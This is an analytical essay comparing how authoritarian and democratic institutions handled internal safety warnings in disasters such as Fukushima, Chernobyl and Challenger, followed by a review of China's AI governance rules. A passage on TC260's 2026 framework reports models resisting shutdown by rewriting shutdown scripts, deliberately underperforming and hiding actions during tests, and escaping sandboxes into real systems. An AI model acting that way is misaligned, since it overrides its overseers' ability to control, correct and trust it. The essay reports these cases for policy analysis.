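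TEPCO's own engineers then warned the company. In 2002 a government earthquake panel had said that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast. When TEPCO applied this to Fukushima Daiichi in 2008, it calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. The plant's official estimate was under 6 metres, and the ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above the sea. That July, Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive, decided to ask a civil engineering society to study the method instead of ordering protective work. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a wave of about that height flooded the plant and knocked out most of its emergency power, and three reactor cores melted.

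Muto and his colleagues argued that the estimate was speculative, and experts did disagree about the panel's forecast. Public prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' review board forced a trial of three former executives. The trial made internal emails and meeting records public. The court acquitted all three in 2019, and the Supreme Court let the acquittals stand in 2025.

### A disaster "made in Japan"?

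Japan's parliament set up a commission, led by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, that was independent of the government and the industry. It interviewed more than 1,100 people and held its hearings in public. In July 2012 it attributed the accident to "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and depended on the power companies for expertise. In the early 1990s another government safety body had asked the companies to help write the justification for not planning for a long loss of power.

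In his introduction to the English edition, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "made in Japan". He blamed ingrained habits of Japanese culture such as reflexive obedience and a reluctance to question authority, and suggested that other Japanese people in those jobs might well have done the same. The Japanese edition did not contain this passage.

If Kurokawa was right, national culture competes with regime type as an explanation, since a deferential society could silence engineers under any constitution. Gerald Curtis, an American specialist in Japanese politics, objected in the Financial Times that blaming culture excuses the individuals who made the decisions. The commission's findings also point to more ordinary causes, such as placing the regulator inside the ministry that promotes the industry, which would probably weaken it in any country.

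The Onagawa nuclear plant is even harder to reconcile with an explanation based on national culture. It was closer to the earthquake's epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and met a tsunami of about 13 metres. But its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it nearly 15 metres above the sea, partly because the engineer Yanosuke Hirai had insisted on high ground in the 1960s. Hirai worked in the same national culture as TEPCO's staff, and his company took his advice. Thiokol's engineers in Utah fell silent on the telephone, and Japanese deference cannot explain that. A company's internal culture may matter a great deal, but these cases give little reason to think that nationality determines it.

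### Similar warnings, different delays

Before the accidents, the democratic cases look much like the Soviet ones. Specialists noticed the hazards and reported them, but managers facing deadlines or tight budgets put off acting. The safety authorities were weak or, at Windscale, did not yet exist. TEPCO's handling of its tsunami estimate was not obviously better than the Soviet designers' handling of the 1983 rod measurements.

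The greater difference is in how long the main facts stayed secret.

| Accident | Main fact withheld | Time until it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Mayak, 1957 | The explosion itself | 32 years |
| Windscale, 1957 | The full inquiry report | 30 years |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | The leak from a military plant | 13 years |
| Challenger, 1986 | The engineers' objections | 23 days |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The fault in the control rods | About 18 months |
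| Fukushima, 2011 | The 2008 tsunami estimate | About 5 months |

The British public knew about the Windscale fire within days and its likely cause within a month, a difference from Mayak that the table does not show. Macmillan could still keep the inquiry's report secret for as long as he did because Windscale was a military plant and the law let him. Challenger exploded on television, so NASA could not hide the accident, and because the shuttle was a civilian spacecraft, NASA had much less legal power to hide the reasons.

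In the Challenger and Fukushima cases, people outside the hierarchy could also act without its permission. Reporters broadcast what Thiokol had forbidden its engineers to say, and Japanese citizens overruled the prosecutors. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable until about 1989. These outsiders still depended on insiders and on luck. McDonald might not have been in the room on 10 February, and the public learned only in 2016 that TEPCO had avoided the word "meltdown" for two months on its president's instructions.

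Publicity did not reliably fix the organisations. NASA changed its launch procedures so that contractors' objections would reach senior managers, but in 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and investigators again found that organisational barriers had stifled professional disagreement. In Japan, TEPCO's leaders lost their jobs over the 2002 scandal, but the regulator stayed inside the same ministry until 2012, the year after the meltdowns.

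## What the historical cases share, and what data across countries add

The table below compares ten cases. The last column shows how long it took the public to learn the main fact that officials or managers had withheld. The Sverdlovsk entries for the first three steps are based on Alibek's second-hand account.

| Case | Noticing | Reporting | Acting | Disclosing | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
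| Mayak, 1948–57 | Film badges recorded workers' doses | Plant doctors diagnosed radiation sickness | Doses fell, but only after about five years | Officials moved villagers without saying why | 32 years (the 1957 explosion) |
| Windscale, 1957 | A visiting physicist saw the danger of stored energy | Staff warned about filters and, by some accounts, the new loads | Managers added filters but too few instruments | The government announced the fire but withheld the full inquiry report | 30 years (the report) |
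| R-16 missile, 1960 | Crews found a leak and a faulty panel | The range's head says he proposed draining the fuel | Superiors refused | Newspapers reported an air crash | 29 years (the explosion) |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | A worker found a filter missing | Senior officers knew that night | The plant stopped production but did not warn the city | Officials blamed meat | 13 years (the leak) |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Specialists had measured both faults by 1983 | Internal papers, and a letter to every plant | The rods stayed the same until after the accident | The delegation in Vienna left out the rods | About 18 months (the rod fault) |
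| Challenger, 1986 | Engineers saw burned O-rings from 1981 | Memos and a teleconference | Managers waived a launch restriction six times | The contractor told its engineers not to talk | 23 days (their objections) |
| Fukushima, 2011 | TEPCO calculated a 15.7-metre wave in 2008 | Staff told an executive | The executive asked for another study | The regulator got the figure four days before the wave | About 5 months (the estimate) |
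| Wenzhou, 2011 | A technician found three bad signals and missed a fourth | The ministry knew of faults on new lines | Trains kept running | Propaganda officials restricted reporting | About 5 months (the official causes) |
| Wuhan, 2019 | Doctors saw an unexplained pneumonia | A hospital told the district | The city investigated but bypassed the national system | Officials announced cases but not the spread between people | About 3 weeks (the spread) |
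| Taishan, 2021 | The operator and its French partner found damaged fuel | The regulator knew | The operator stopped the reactor, later than EDF wanted | A foreign news report came first | About 8 months (the damage) |

In all ten cases, authoritarian and democratic alike, somebody inside saw at least part of the danger, usually well before outsiders did. The two groups also look alike in how insiders acted on what they saw, but this is partly because of how the cases were selected. If managers at Fukushima or NIKIET had fixed the fault in time, there would have been no accident, and the case would probably not be in the table.

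People reported concerns in both kinds of country, and some in each suffered for it, but the punishment came from different sources. The Soviet and Chinese states themselves punished Sakharov and Li Wenliang for communicating outside approved channels, whereas Boisjoly's trouble came from colleagues and his industry. Congress could also threaten Thiokol on the engineers' behalf, while the Soviet Union had no comparable body for most of its history.

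### Military secrecy and disclosure

The widest gap is in disclosure, but judged by length of delay alone, military secrecy explains more of it than the political system does. In the last column, every delay of more than ten years belongs to a military programme, and Windscale's is about as long as the Soviet ones. Every civilian case came out within two years, including all three Chinese ones.

The lengths of secrecy are misleading, however, because Britain withheld only a report on its accident, while the Soviet Union concealed the accident itself. Mayak and Windscale are the best pair for separating the two explanations, since both were military plutonium plants and both accidents happened in the autumn of 1957. Although secrecy and technology were roughly equal, the two governments still differed greatly in whether they told residents that an accident had happened, which was what residents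 most needed to know.

The Wenzhou train crash shows that an authoritarian government's urge to control bad news does not depend on military secrecy. A passenger railway has no military secrets, yet propaganda officials still told journalists not to look into the causes. The order failed because the wreck was in plain view and most of the media disobeyed. This was partly because microblogs existed by then, which Soviet witnesses in 1957 did not have, so comparing modern China with the Soviet Union is partly a comparison of two eras.

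Production pressure appears in almost every row, from Britain's hydrogen bomb to Thiokol's contract. Because it is so common, it helps explain why managers put off acting, but not why only some governments told the public. Poverty explains some Soviet delays, such as those caused by a shortage of good computers for modelling the reactor, but it cannot explain the delays at TEPCO.

### Deaths from disasters

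Studies that compare many countries avoid some of the selection problem, because they include places where nothing notable happened. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, used annual disaster deaths in 73 nations from 1980 to 2002. Richer nations had as many natural disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

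Natural disasters are useful for comparing governments because a government's negligence cannot cause an earthquake. If two countries have similar earthquakes and one loses far more people, the difference must come from what they built beforehand and what they did afterwards. But since neither government could have prevented the earthquake, the comparison is weak evidence of whether a government prevents accidents in its own reactors.

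*Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths* estimates that democracy lowers deaths from epidemics by about 70 per cent, other things being equal, and attributes this mainly to free elections and limits on executive power. PRIO's *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* calculates that average flood deaths would fall by nearly half if every country matched New Zealand in democracy, institutional quality and peace. Because that calculation changes all three at once, it does not isolate the effect of democracy.

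All these studies depend on somebody counting the dead. If authoritarian governments undercount, the true difference is larger than the published one.

### Missing and inflated figures

In *Why Democracies Disseminate More Data than Autocracies*, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2018) report that democracies publish more data than autocracies do. Their transparency index covers 125 countries from 1980 to 2010 and uses the economic and social statistics that governments supply to the World Bank. They use a statistical model to infer each government's general tendency to withhold data from gaps in those statistics. The index measures only whether a government publishes a figure, so false figures count as published.

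In Princeton University's *Q&A* about their book, the three political scientists report that transparency makes democracies more stable but may make autocracies less stable. An authoritarian government that withholds accident figures may thus be acting in its own interest, which would make it harder to persuade the government to publish them.

Checking published figures requires a second measure that the government does not control. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite images of lights at night, which are generally brighter in larger economies and which officials cannot easily fake. He estimated how much reported GDP rises when a country's lights grow by 1 per cent. The rise was larger in autocracies, even after he allowed for other differences between countries. He concluded that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35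 per cent, so a real rate of 3 per cent would be reported as roughly 4.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, tested whether the pattern arises because light and output are related differently in autocracies, which may have more heavy industry or still be extending their power grids. Accounting for economic structure, urbanisation, electrification or statistical capacity did not remove the pattern. The gap was also wider when a government had more reason to exaggerate, such as in years of low growth or before elections, which a difference in lighting alone would be unlikely to explain.

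### Covid deaths

Neumayer and Plümper (2022), in *Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage?*, applied the same idea to a real emergency. They compared official Covid deaths with excess deaths (deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years). Their more reliable sample has monthly data from March 2020 to December 2021 for 93 countries that published total deaths. A larger sample of 158 countries uses World Health Organization (WHO) estimates where those totals were missing.

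A gap between the two numbers does not prove dishonesty. Overloaded hospitals raise excess deaths from other diseases, and a country with few laboratories will miss infections. Neumayer and Plümper therefore adjusted for recorded infections, age, vaccination, income, lockdown strictness and government effectiveness. They also allowed for seasonal effects, since distancing almost eliminated influenza.

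After these adjustments, more democratic countries had slightly more official Covid deaths but, in the better sample, fewer excess deaths. The apparent success of autocracies existed only in their own statistics. The most autocratic countries left 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people unexplained each month than the most democratic ones. In a country of 50 million people, that is

12.7 × 50,000,000 / 100,000 = 6,350 deaths a month

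The result holds with most measures of democracy, but with one it is weaker in the better sample and not statistically significant in the larger one. The larger sample is known to be biased towards finding no relationship, because the WHO's model uses official Covid deaths to predict total deaths. A government that hides Covid deaths therefore also lowers the WHO's estimate of its total deaths. Turkey stopped publishing its total deaths, so its official Covid count can't be checked against them.

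Neumayer and Plümper claim to prove intent only in Belarus, which never reported more than 11 deaths in a day before 18 August 2021. Other countries could report a low total without inventing anything, by defining a Covid death very narrowly. In *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate*, Cassan and Van Steenvoort also found a more nuanced picture after accounting for pre-pandemic differences between countries.

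Neumayer and Plümper disagree with Hollyer and his co-authors about motive. They think every government wants to look successful in an emergency, and that democracies cheat less because independent health bodies and free media make cheating harder and riskier. This explanation fits the accident cases better, because Macmillan and TEPCO's managers had plenty of reasons to keep quiet, and outcomes differed mostly because of who else could speak.

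### Few direct tests on accidents

There seems to be no published study that tests whether regime type affects the rate of nuclear accidents. The numbers may be too small for one. According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), accidents costing more than $20 million now happen at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one a year worldwide. Suppose authoritarian countries ran 100 reactors for 20 years at a rate of 0.0025. They would expect

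100 × 20 × 0.0025 = 5 accidents

If authoritarian rule made accidents 50 per cent more likely, a group of reactors that would otherwise average five accidents over two decades would average 7.5. But a group with the ordinary rate would have eight or more about 13 per cent of the time by chance, so even two decades of complete and honest records would not settle whether authoritarian rule raises the risk.

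Minor incidents are much more common, but counting them makes plants that hide incidents look safer. In *Are Older Nuclear Reactors Less Safe?*, Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017) had data on over 19,000 safety events that French plants declared between 1997 and 2015, but warned that the number declared depends partly on how open each manager is. They therefore relied on events such as automatic shutdowns, which nobody can fail to detect or declare. The same approach might work across countries if regulators everywhere published the data.

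The closest cross-country test for nuclear power is Choi, Roh and Chang (2019), *The Correlation of Stable NPP Operation with the State of Democracy*. It compared 30 countries by the share of reactor output lost to unplanned shutdowns, overrunning repairs and similar causes. Countries with freer elections lost slightly more output in 2017, as did countries with better-functioning governments in 2018. Each link explained only about 11 per cent of the variation. The study tested five aspects of democracy in each of two years and accepted a one-in-ten chance of a false positive in each test, so luck alone would produce about one such link.

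Even a solid result would be ambiguous, because a reactor that never stops may be well run or may have a regulator who is afraid to stop it. Choi and colleagues themselves raise this concern about Russia and China.

For industrial accidents, the closest thing to a direct test is *Do sanctions spell disaster?* (2020). It argues that sanctions reduce companies' revenue and tempt them to spend less on safety, and that governments facing elections have more reason to stop them. It finds that accident damage rises under sanctions only in countries that are not democracies. This supports the suspicion that authoritarian regulators are more likely to let companies cut back on safety when money is short, but the study does not compare democracies with other countries in ordinary years.

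Several other studies test rival causes. Yamamura (2011), in *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, used data from 98 countries and found that corruption makes industrial and transport disasters more likely. The study in effect compared each country with itself over time, which removes lasting features such as a stable political system from the analysis. Blanton and Peksen (2018), in *Pro-Market Policies and Major Industrial Disasters*, found a similar association across 127 countries between disasters and business-friendly regulation, which democracies can also adopt.

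In aviation, a country's income is hard to separate from its politics. *Airline passengers in developing countries face 13 times crash risk as US* (2010) reports Arnold Barnett's finding that even in the more advanced developing countries, the risk of death per flight was seven times that in rich ones. *Political Turbulence and Aviation Safety* (Faure and Cáceres Malachowski, 2025) examined accidents worldwide from 1996 to 2022 and linked political stability to greater safety, though dictatorships can also be stable.

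Researchers looking for the effect of silence in the cockpit found, in early studies, more crashes in countries where people defer more to their superiors. Enomoto and Geisler (2017) pointed out in *Culture and Plane Crashes* that these studies had ignored national income and severe weather. The deference scores are also national survey averages, which may not describe how a trained co-pilot responds when the captain makes a mistake.

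### Country averages and the engineer's warning

These studies give good evidence that authoritarian governments publish fewer and less honest figures, and reasonable evidence that they protect people less well once a disaster starts. They cannot show whether anyone listens when an engineer inside a programme raises a concern. A false public number, like a cover-up after an accident, is consistent with both claims about authoritarian states, because leaders may have the accurate number and keep it secret, or a frightened subordinate may have misled them too.

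Satellites and death registers can check only the published figures, not the ones leaders see. There are hints that officials often mislead their leaders too. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* mentions that the Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census because of the findings. That would have made other statisticians hesitate to report an unwelcome total. The paper also mentions a report that Li Keqiang, a Chinese premier, admitted that official GDP estimates were unreliable. The clustering of reported deaths just under the ceilings in China's provinces also suggests that officials were misleading their superiors as well as the public.

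Country averages also hide differences within a country. The Chinese government improved its railways but wasted the first weeks of the outbreak in Wuhan. Studying how particular institutions change within one country may be more useful. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how new civic groups and ambitious politicians broke up a close alliance of American utilities, the nuclear agency and a congressional committee in the 1970s. It then examines whether the closer regulation that followed made nuclear plants safer. Because the United States was a democracy before and after the change, this kind of comparison can separate the effect of scrutiny from that of regime type.

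### Signs to look for in a running programme

An observer who cannot wait for the archives to open can look for a few things that mattered in the cases above.

- Someone who does not answer for output can stop the work, and has done so at least once when it was costly. A power that nobody has ever used may exist only on paper.
- People who brought bad news have kept their posts or won promotion, including those whose warnings embarrassed a senior figure. Rewards for reporting a minor fault are weaker evidence.
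- A person whose superior rejects a warning has another office to take it to, without needing a famous name or a friend in the leadership.
- Other sites with the same equipment hear about a fault, together with the reason it is dangerous. Chernobyl's operators had the rule about control rods without the reason.
- Somebody outside the programme can obtain the raw data and publish a different conclusion without asking permission.

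## What China's AI governance documents say about internal concerns

Outsiders can read the rules that apply to a Chinese AI company, though not its internal memos. These rules show what the government expects to happen when someone inside the company finds a dangerous fault. Most of them concern what the company should tell officials, and very little in them helps an employee who must first persuade the company.

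### One word for safety and security

Nearly every Chinese document on AI risk is about *anquan*, a word that means both safety from accidents and security against enemies or disorder. Translators have to choose between the two. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a draft law offered to the government, uses *anquan* in both article 4 and article 43. In the English translation, article 4 has the state assure the "safety" of AI, while article 43 requires companies to report "security incidents".

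One national standard from April 2025 has two English names. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls it *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) call it "Basic Security Requirements" in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In his newsletter, ChinAI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding avoids choosing between the two words by writing "safety/security".

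The ambiguity of *anquan* could affect what people report. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model behaves well only during tests. Company rules require staff to report *anquan* incidents, but managers associate the word with hackers, leaks and banned content. The engineer may reasonably conclude that the discovery does not count as one. The ambiguity could also help engineers raise concerns, because they can present a technical worry as a matter of national security, which managers are less likely to ignore.

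### Rules, standards and promises

The documents fall into four groups: binding rules, standards and guidance from technical bodies, voluntary pledges by companies, and statements by the Communist Party.

| Document | Status | What it asks of a company | What a worried employee can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Register the model and pass an assessment before public release | An official review, mainly of content |
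| Cybersecurity Law amendment, October 2025 | Binding law | Nothing new on AI | An older clause on reporting threats to networks |
| Ethics review measures, April 2026 | Binding, on trial | Set up an ethics committee or hire one | A committee to approach |
| Basic requirements for generative AI, April 2025 | Recommended standard | Check for 31 kinds of risk | A checklist |
| Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance | Prepare for incidents and grade them | A scale for describing how serious a fault is |
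| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Build safety into every stage | An official description of models that deceive testers |
| Safety commitments, December 2024 and July 2025 | Voluntary pledge | Test before release and repair weaknesses | A public promise to quote |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Party statement | Nothing directly | Political cover for raising the subject |

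The strongest check in force is the 2023 regulation on generative AI. As James Zhang and colleagues describe it, a company whose model could influence public opinion must register the model and pass an assessment before release. The company must show that the model upholds core socialist values, does not discriminate and is adequately transparent and reliable. An employee who finds a breach of these rules has a strong argument, because the company could lose its permission to launch. The argument is weaker if the employee's concern is that the model could help somebody build a weapon, since the current rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The regulation also covers only public services, so it does not apply to a model that a company uses just for its own research.

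In October 2025 legislators added a passage to the Cybersecurity Law that mentions monitoring and assessing AI risks, but AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, concluded that it creates no new binding obligations for developers. An older clause of the same law is probably more useful to an employee, because it lets anyone report conduct that endangers network security and requires the receiving department to keep the person's identity confidential. An engineer could use it if a model had broken into another company's servers. It fits less well if the model has only deceived its testers, because no network is in danger yet. Confidentiality also depends on the officials, since Japan's nuclear regulator gave Kei Sugaoka's name to TEPCO even though Japan had a law protecting whistleblowers at the time.

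### Ethics committees inside companies

The ethics review measures come closest to creating an office that an employee could approach. CSET translated the public draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, and the government issued the final trial version in April 2026. Companies, universities and other organisations that create AI models must set up an ethics committee or hire an outside one. According to CSET's summary, the committee must confirm that the technology does not endanger human lives or undermine the social order led by the Communist Party.

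China's 2023 general rules on research ethics require ethics committees to have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation, and make them responsible for receiving complaints. The organisation must let its committee work independently. A second group of experts must review the committee's decisions on a short list of sensitive projects, including algorithms that can mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous systems that could endanger people's safety or health.

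Formally, a committee can refuse approval, which the Soviet scientists who warned about the RBMK's control rods could not do. But the company sets up and pays for the committee, so the managers who want a product released also choose the people who review it. Hiring an outside committee does not solve this, because the company chooses that committee too. The Soviet nuclear regulator had a similar weakness while it belonged to the reactors' designers.

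A committee responsible for both political content and safety may also neglect safety. Managers can usually tell whether a chatbot has produced a forbidden political statement, and they know the penalty. It is much harder to judge whether a model might one day resist its operators, so a committee that wants to avoid trouble with officials will probably spend more of its time on political content.

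### Standards and pledges

In September 2025, TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and set out a four-phase response covering prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. China uses the same phases for earthquakes and epidemics, and its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI incidents alongside them. A shared scale is useful inside a company because a manager can less easily dismiss a fault as a minor bug when an engineer can classify it as "level two".

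In the recovery phase, companies assess their own response. James Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a blameless postmortem, an inquiry that looks for what failed without trying to punish anyone. This is close to the approach INSAG-4 set out for nuclear managers, and it would be a real change in China, where officials have often punished local staff after accidents. But both the guidelines and the April 2025 standard are voluntary. CSET doubts that anyone can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers and the speed at which they replace their models. Similar production pressure delayed repairs in most of the historical cases.

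In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments that an industry alliance had organised with state backing. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards, and set up ways to manage vulnerabilities and other risks. Each company decides whether these include a channel for staff to raise concerns.

A revised version in July 2025 added the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and five more companies signed. According to IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) ("China AI safety commitments framework released"), the alliance's secretariat planned to follow up with disclosure and testing. The secretariat belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. Public promises can help employees hold managers to them, but only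 if someone outside the company checks whether the company has kept them.

### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, describes the first version in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) as an attempt to build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the second version refined the list of risks and added principles for grading them. The second version also made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

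The third version appeared on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released") names the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet and AI regulator, as the body that guided the work. Research institutes, companies and one of the regulator's technical centres took part in the drafting, so model developers helped to write their own guidance. This probably improved its technical detail, but companies are unlikely to have asked for duties that would be expensive to meet.

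None of the versions is binding. Carnegie Endowment described the second version as a possible preview of technical standards and perhaps regulations. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again"), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that regulators can still measure companies against the third version. That gives companies a reason to follow it. But voluntary guidance cannot create a legal duty to report a fault, and an employee cannot sue a company for ignoring it.

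The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes an unusual passage on AI that speeds up its own development. It describes models that learn, optimise and improve themselves, and calls for vigilance in case the technology's speed and direction exceed what people can predict and control. One of the framework's principles is to keep AI under human control at all times through laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans.

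A separate box describes behaviour that developers have already seen. Some models refused to stop when users told them to, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Others recognised they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Models trying to raise their test scores also broke out of isolated environments and into real computer systems elsewhere.

TC260 attributes these examples to industry reports and names no developer. The last example closely resembles an incident OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which a model being tested broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) ("China fits AI with a 'safety valve'") describes it alongside three intrusions by Anthropic's Claude. If TC260 based its example on the OpenAI incident, Chinese standard-setters learned of the hazard because an American company had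 disclosed it.

The passage could make faults easier to notice and report in China. An engineer who sees a model hiding its abilities can now show a manager an official text that describes this behavior. Chernobyl's operators had no such text to help them interpret the alarms they thought were false.

The framework also covers safety management within companies and gives guidelines for developing models. According to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 focuses on"), companies should improve their internal rules and emergency procedures so that they can detect, locate and deal with problems. One expert it interviewed described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Another suggested that industry associations pass incident notices to customers and security firms. An official from the regulator's technical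 centre acknowledged that China still lacks regular professional testing of models' safeguards.

TC260 sees problems with both closed and open-weight models. If a company keeps a model private, it designs the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them. If it releases the weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download, users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. A warning about an open-weight model is therefore much more useful before release than after, but the period before release is also when the people in charge are under the most pressure to meet a deadline.

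### The draft law and its missing clause

Only a law could give an employee enforceable protection, and China has no general law on AI. The State Council first announced plans for one in 2023. Scholars have since published several drafts, and the one by Zhang Linghan and six co-authors is one of the two best known.

The draft AI law by Zhang Linghan and colleagues does not protect employees who report a danger. Its article on workers' rights instead forbids employers to punish or dismiss people solely on the basis of an AI system's decision. Another article requires regulators to accept complaints and reports about AI products. An employee could submit one, but nothing in the draft would stop the company from retaliating.

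The draft would require much more of companies. They would have to report major incidents promptly. Developers of "critical AI", which includes foundation models above a certain size, would need a safety department, an emergency plan and at least one risk assessment a year. They would also have to tell users about the risks they find. Each would have to name a person responsible for AI protection and publish that person's contact details, so an engineer with a concern would at least know whom to contact.

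That person would also risk personal penalties. After a serious violation, regulators could fine the responsible managers between 100,000 and 1 million yuan each and temporarily ban them from similar posts. A company that runs an effective compliance system, cooperates with investigators and accepts its penalty could have the penalty reduced or cancelled.

An example with invented numbers shows why this leniency might not be enough. Suppose a manager expects a fine of 200,000 yuan after reporting a violation, and 1 million if regulators discover it some other way. If money is all that matters, reporting is the better choice only when the chance of discovery is above

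200,000 / 1,000,000 = 20 per cent

When a regulator has few inspectors, it may well be less likely to discover a problem, and the manager stays quiet. Discovery is more likely if employees can safely go to the regulator, so protecting them would also make managers more likely to report. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers instead directly reduces the manager's risk in reporting, by not treating a serious incident report as an admission of wrongdoing.

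The draft also exempts scientific research and free, open-source AI. Dangerous behaviour often appears first in research, and open models are a large part of what Chinese companies release. ifeng cites a study in which Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads over a year, slightly more than American ones. If courts treated open weights as open source, the reporting duties would not apply to some of the country's most widely used models.

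AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends a stronger law that protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be violations and leaves the list of possible risks open. As a lower standard, it suggests wording similar to California's SB 53, which covers foreseeable risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars in damage. Chinese law already has a precedent for protecting people who report risks. The Work Safety Law forbids employers to dismiss workers for reporting safety problems, although it is unclear whether a court would apply that to reports about a language model.

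The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences produced the other well-known draft, which DigiChina translated as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the draft proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk work. Zhang Linghan's group would instead divide oversight among existing departments. A single regulator would probably be better for an employee with a warning. After Chernobyl, members of the Politburo had trouble finding out which of several bodies was responsible for accidents, and an engineer with a warning would have had the same trouble beforehand.

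In October 2026, scholars at Zhejiang University published another draft AI law. Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) ("Zhejiang University's draft AI law") reports that the draft protects users' rights and responds to companies' complaints about duplicated rules and too many approvals before release.

The government itself has published no draft. In May 2026 the State Council promised, in its plan for the year, to speed up a comprehensive law on the "healthy development" of AI. But the legislature's plan left the timing of any review open, as Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) ("Give priority to encouraging innovation and supporting development") reports.

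On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said work would speed up on what Caixin calls a basic, comprehensive law. Safety standards would cover a model's whole life cycle, and developers and operators would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. How much the disclosures help will depend on who receives them. If only a ministry does, other laboratories with the same fault may learn as little as other RBMK plants did from the Leningrad accident. Wang also promised transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies can experiment under looser rules.

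Wang's planning agency is responsible for economic growth. A similar arrangement weakened Japan's nuclear regulator. China's case differs so far because the Cyberspace Administration, whose main task is controlling information, has led on AI safety. But if the planning agency shapes the law, it will have to weigh protection for employees against companies' wish for lighter rules.

### How experts reached the leadership

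Chinese scientists have been able to raise the most serious risks of AI without obvious harm to their careers. In September 2024 Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan joined foreign experts in calling on governments to prepare for AI emergencies. Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xue chairs the government's expert committee on AI governance. TC260 released its draft emergency guidelines that December. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI.

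The order of events fits the channelling claim, but it doesn't prove that the scientists caused the policy. China already had a large emergency management system, and officials could have extended it to AI without the scientists' advice.

China's AI safety association, founded in February 2025, made contact between these groups more regular. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, while its Chinese name puts development first and calls it a research network. A deputy mayor, an official from the planning agency's innovation centre, Yao and the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio all spoke at its meeting in Shanghai in July 2025. CAICT, a member, presented the revised company commitments there with Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

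Some experts already work for the state, so they hardly need a channel to officials. According to ChinAI, four experts with ties to CAICT, the industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry wrote a 2025 CAICT report on AI risk. Their findings can reach officials quickly, but they are less free than outsiders to write that one of those ministries has made a mistake.

Warnings have come even from the Central Party School. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From second-order control to fourth-order avoidance"), Weng Chunlu (2025) uses an AI "Chernobyl accident" as a metaphor for the worst risks. Weng calls for safety thresholds that allow for the worst case and for transparency about algorithms, data and people's interactions with machines. The Chernobyl inquiries, however, found that secrecy between ministries was at least as dangerous as secrecy about the technology.

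The leadership did not take up every warning. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration organises, published a report that described AI as a possible threat to human survival. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. *AI Safety in China* concluded that experts, rather than top leaders, were still driving the discussion of frontier risks there.

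By September 2026, TC260 had expressed a similar concern in official guidance, in a passage on self-improving AI written under the Cyberspace Administration's direction. The experts or the reports of models breaking into real computer systems may have influenced that passage. But guidance from a standards committee is weaker evidence of what top leaders think than a speech by Xi.

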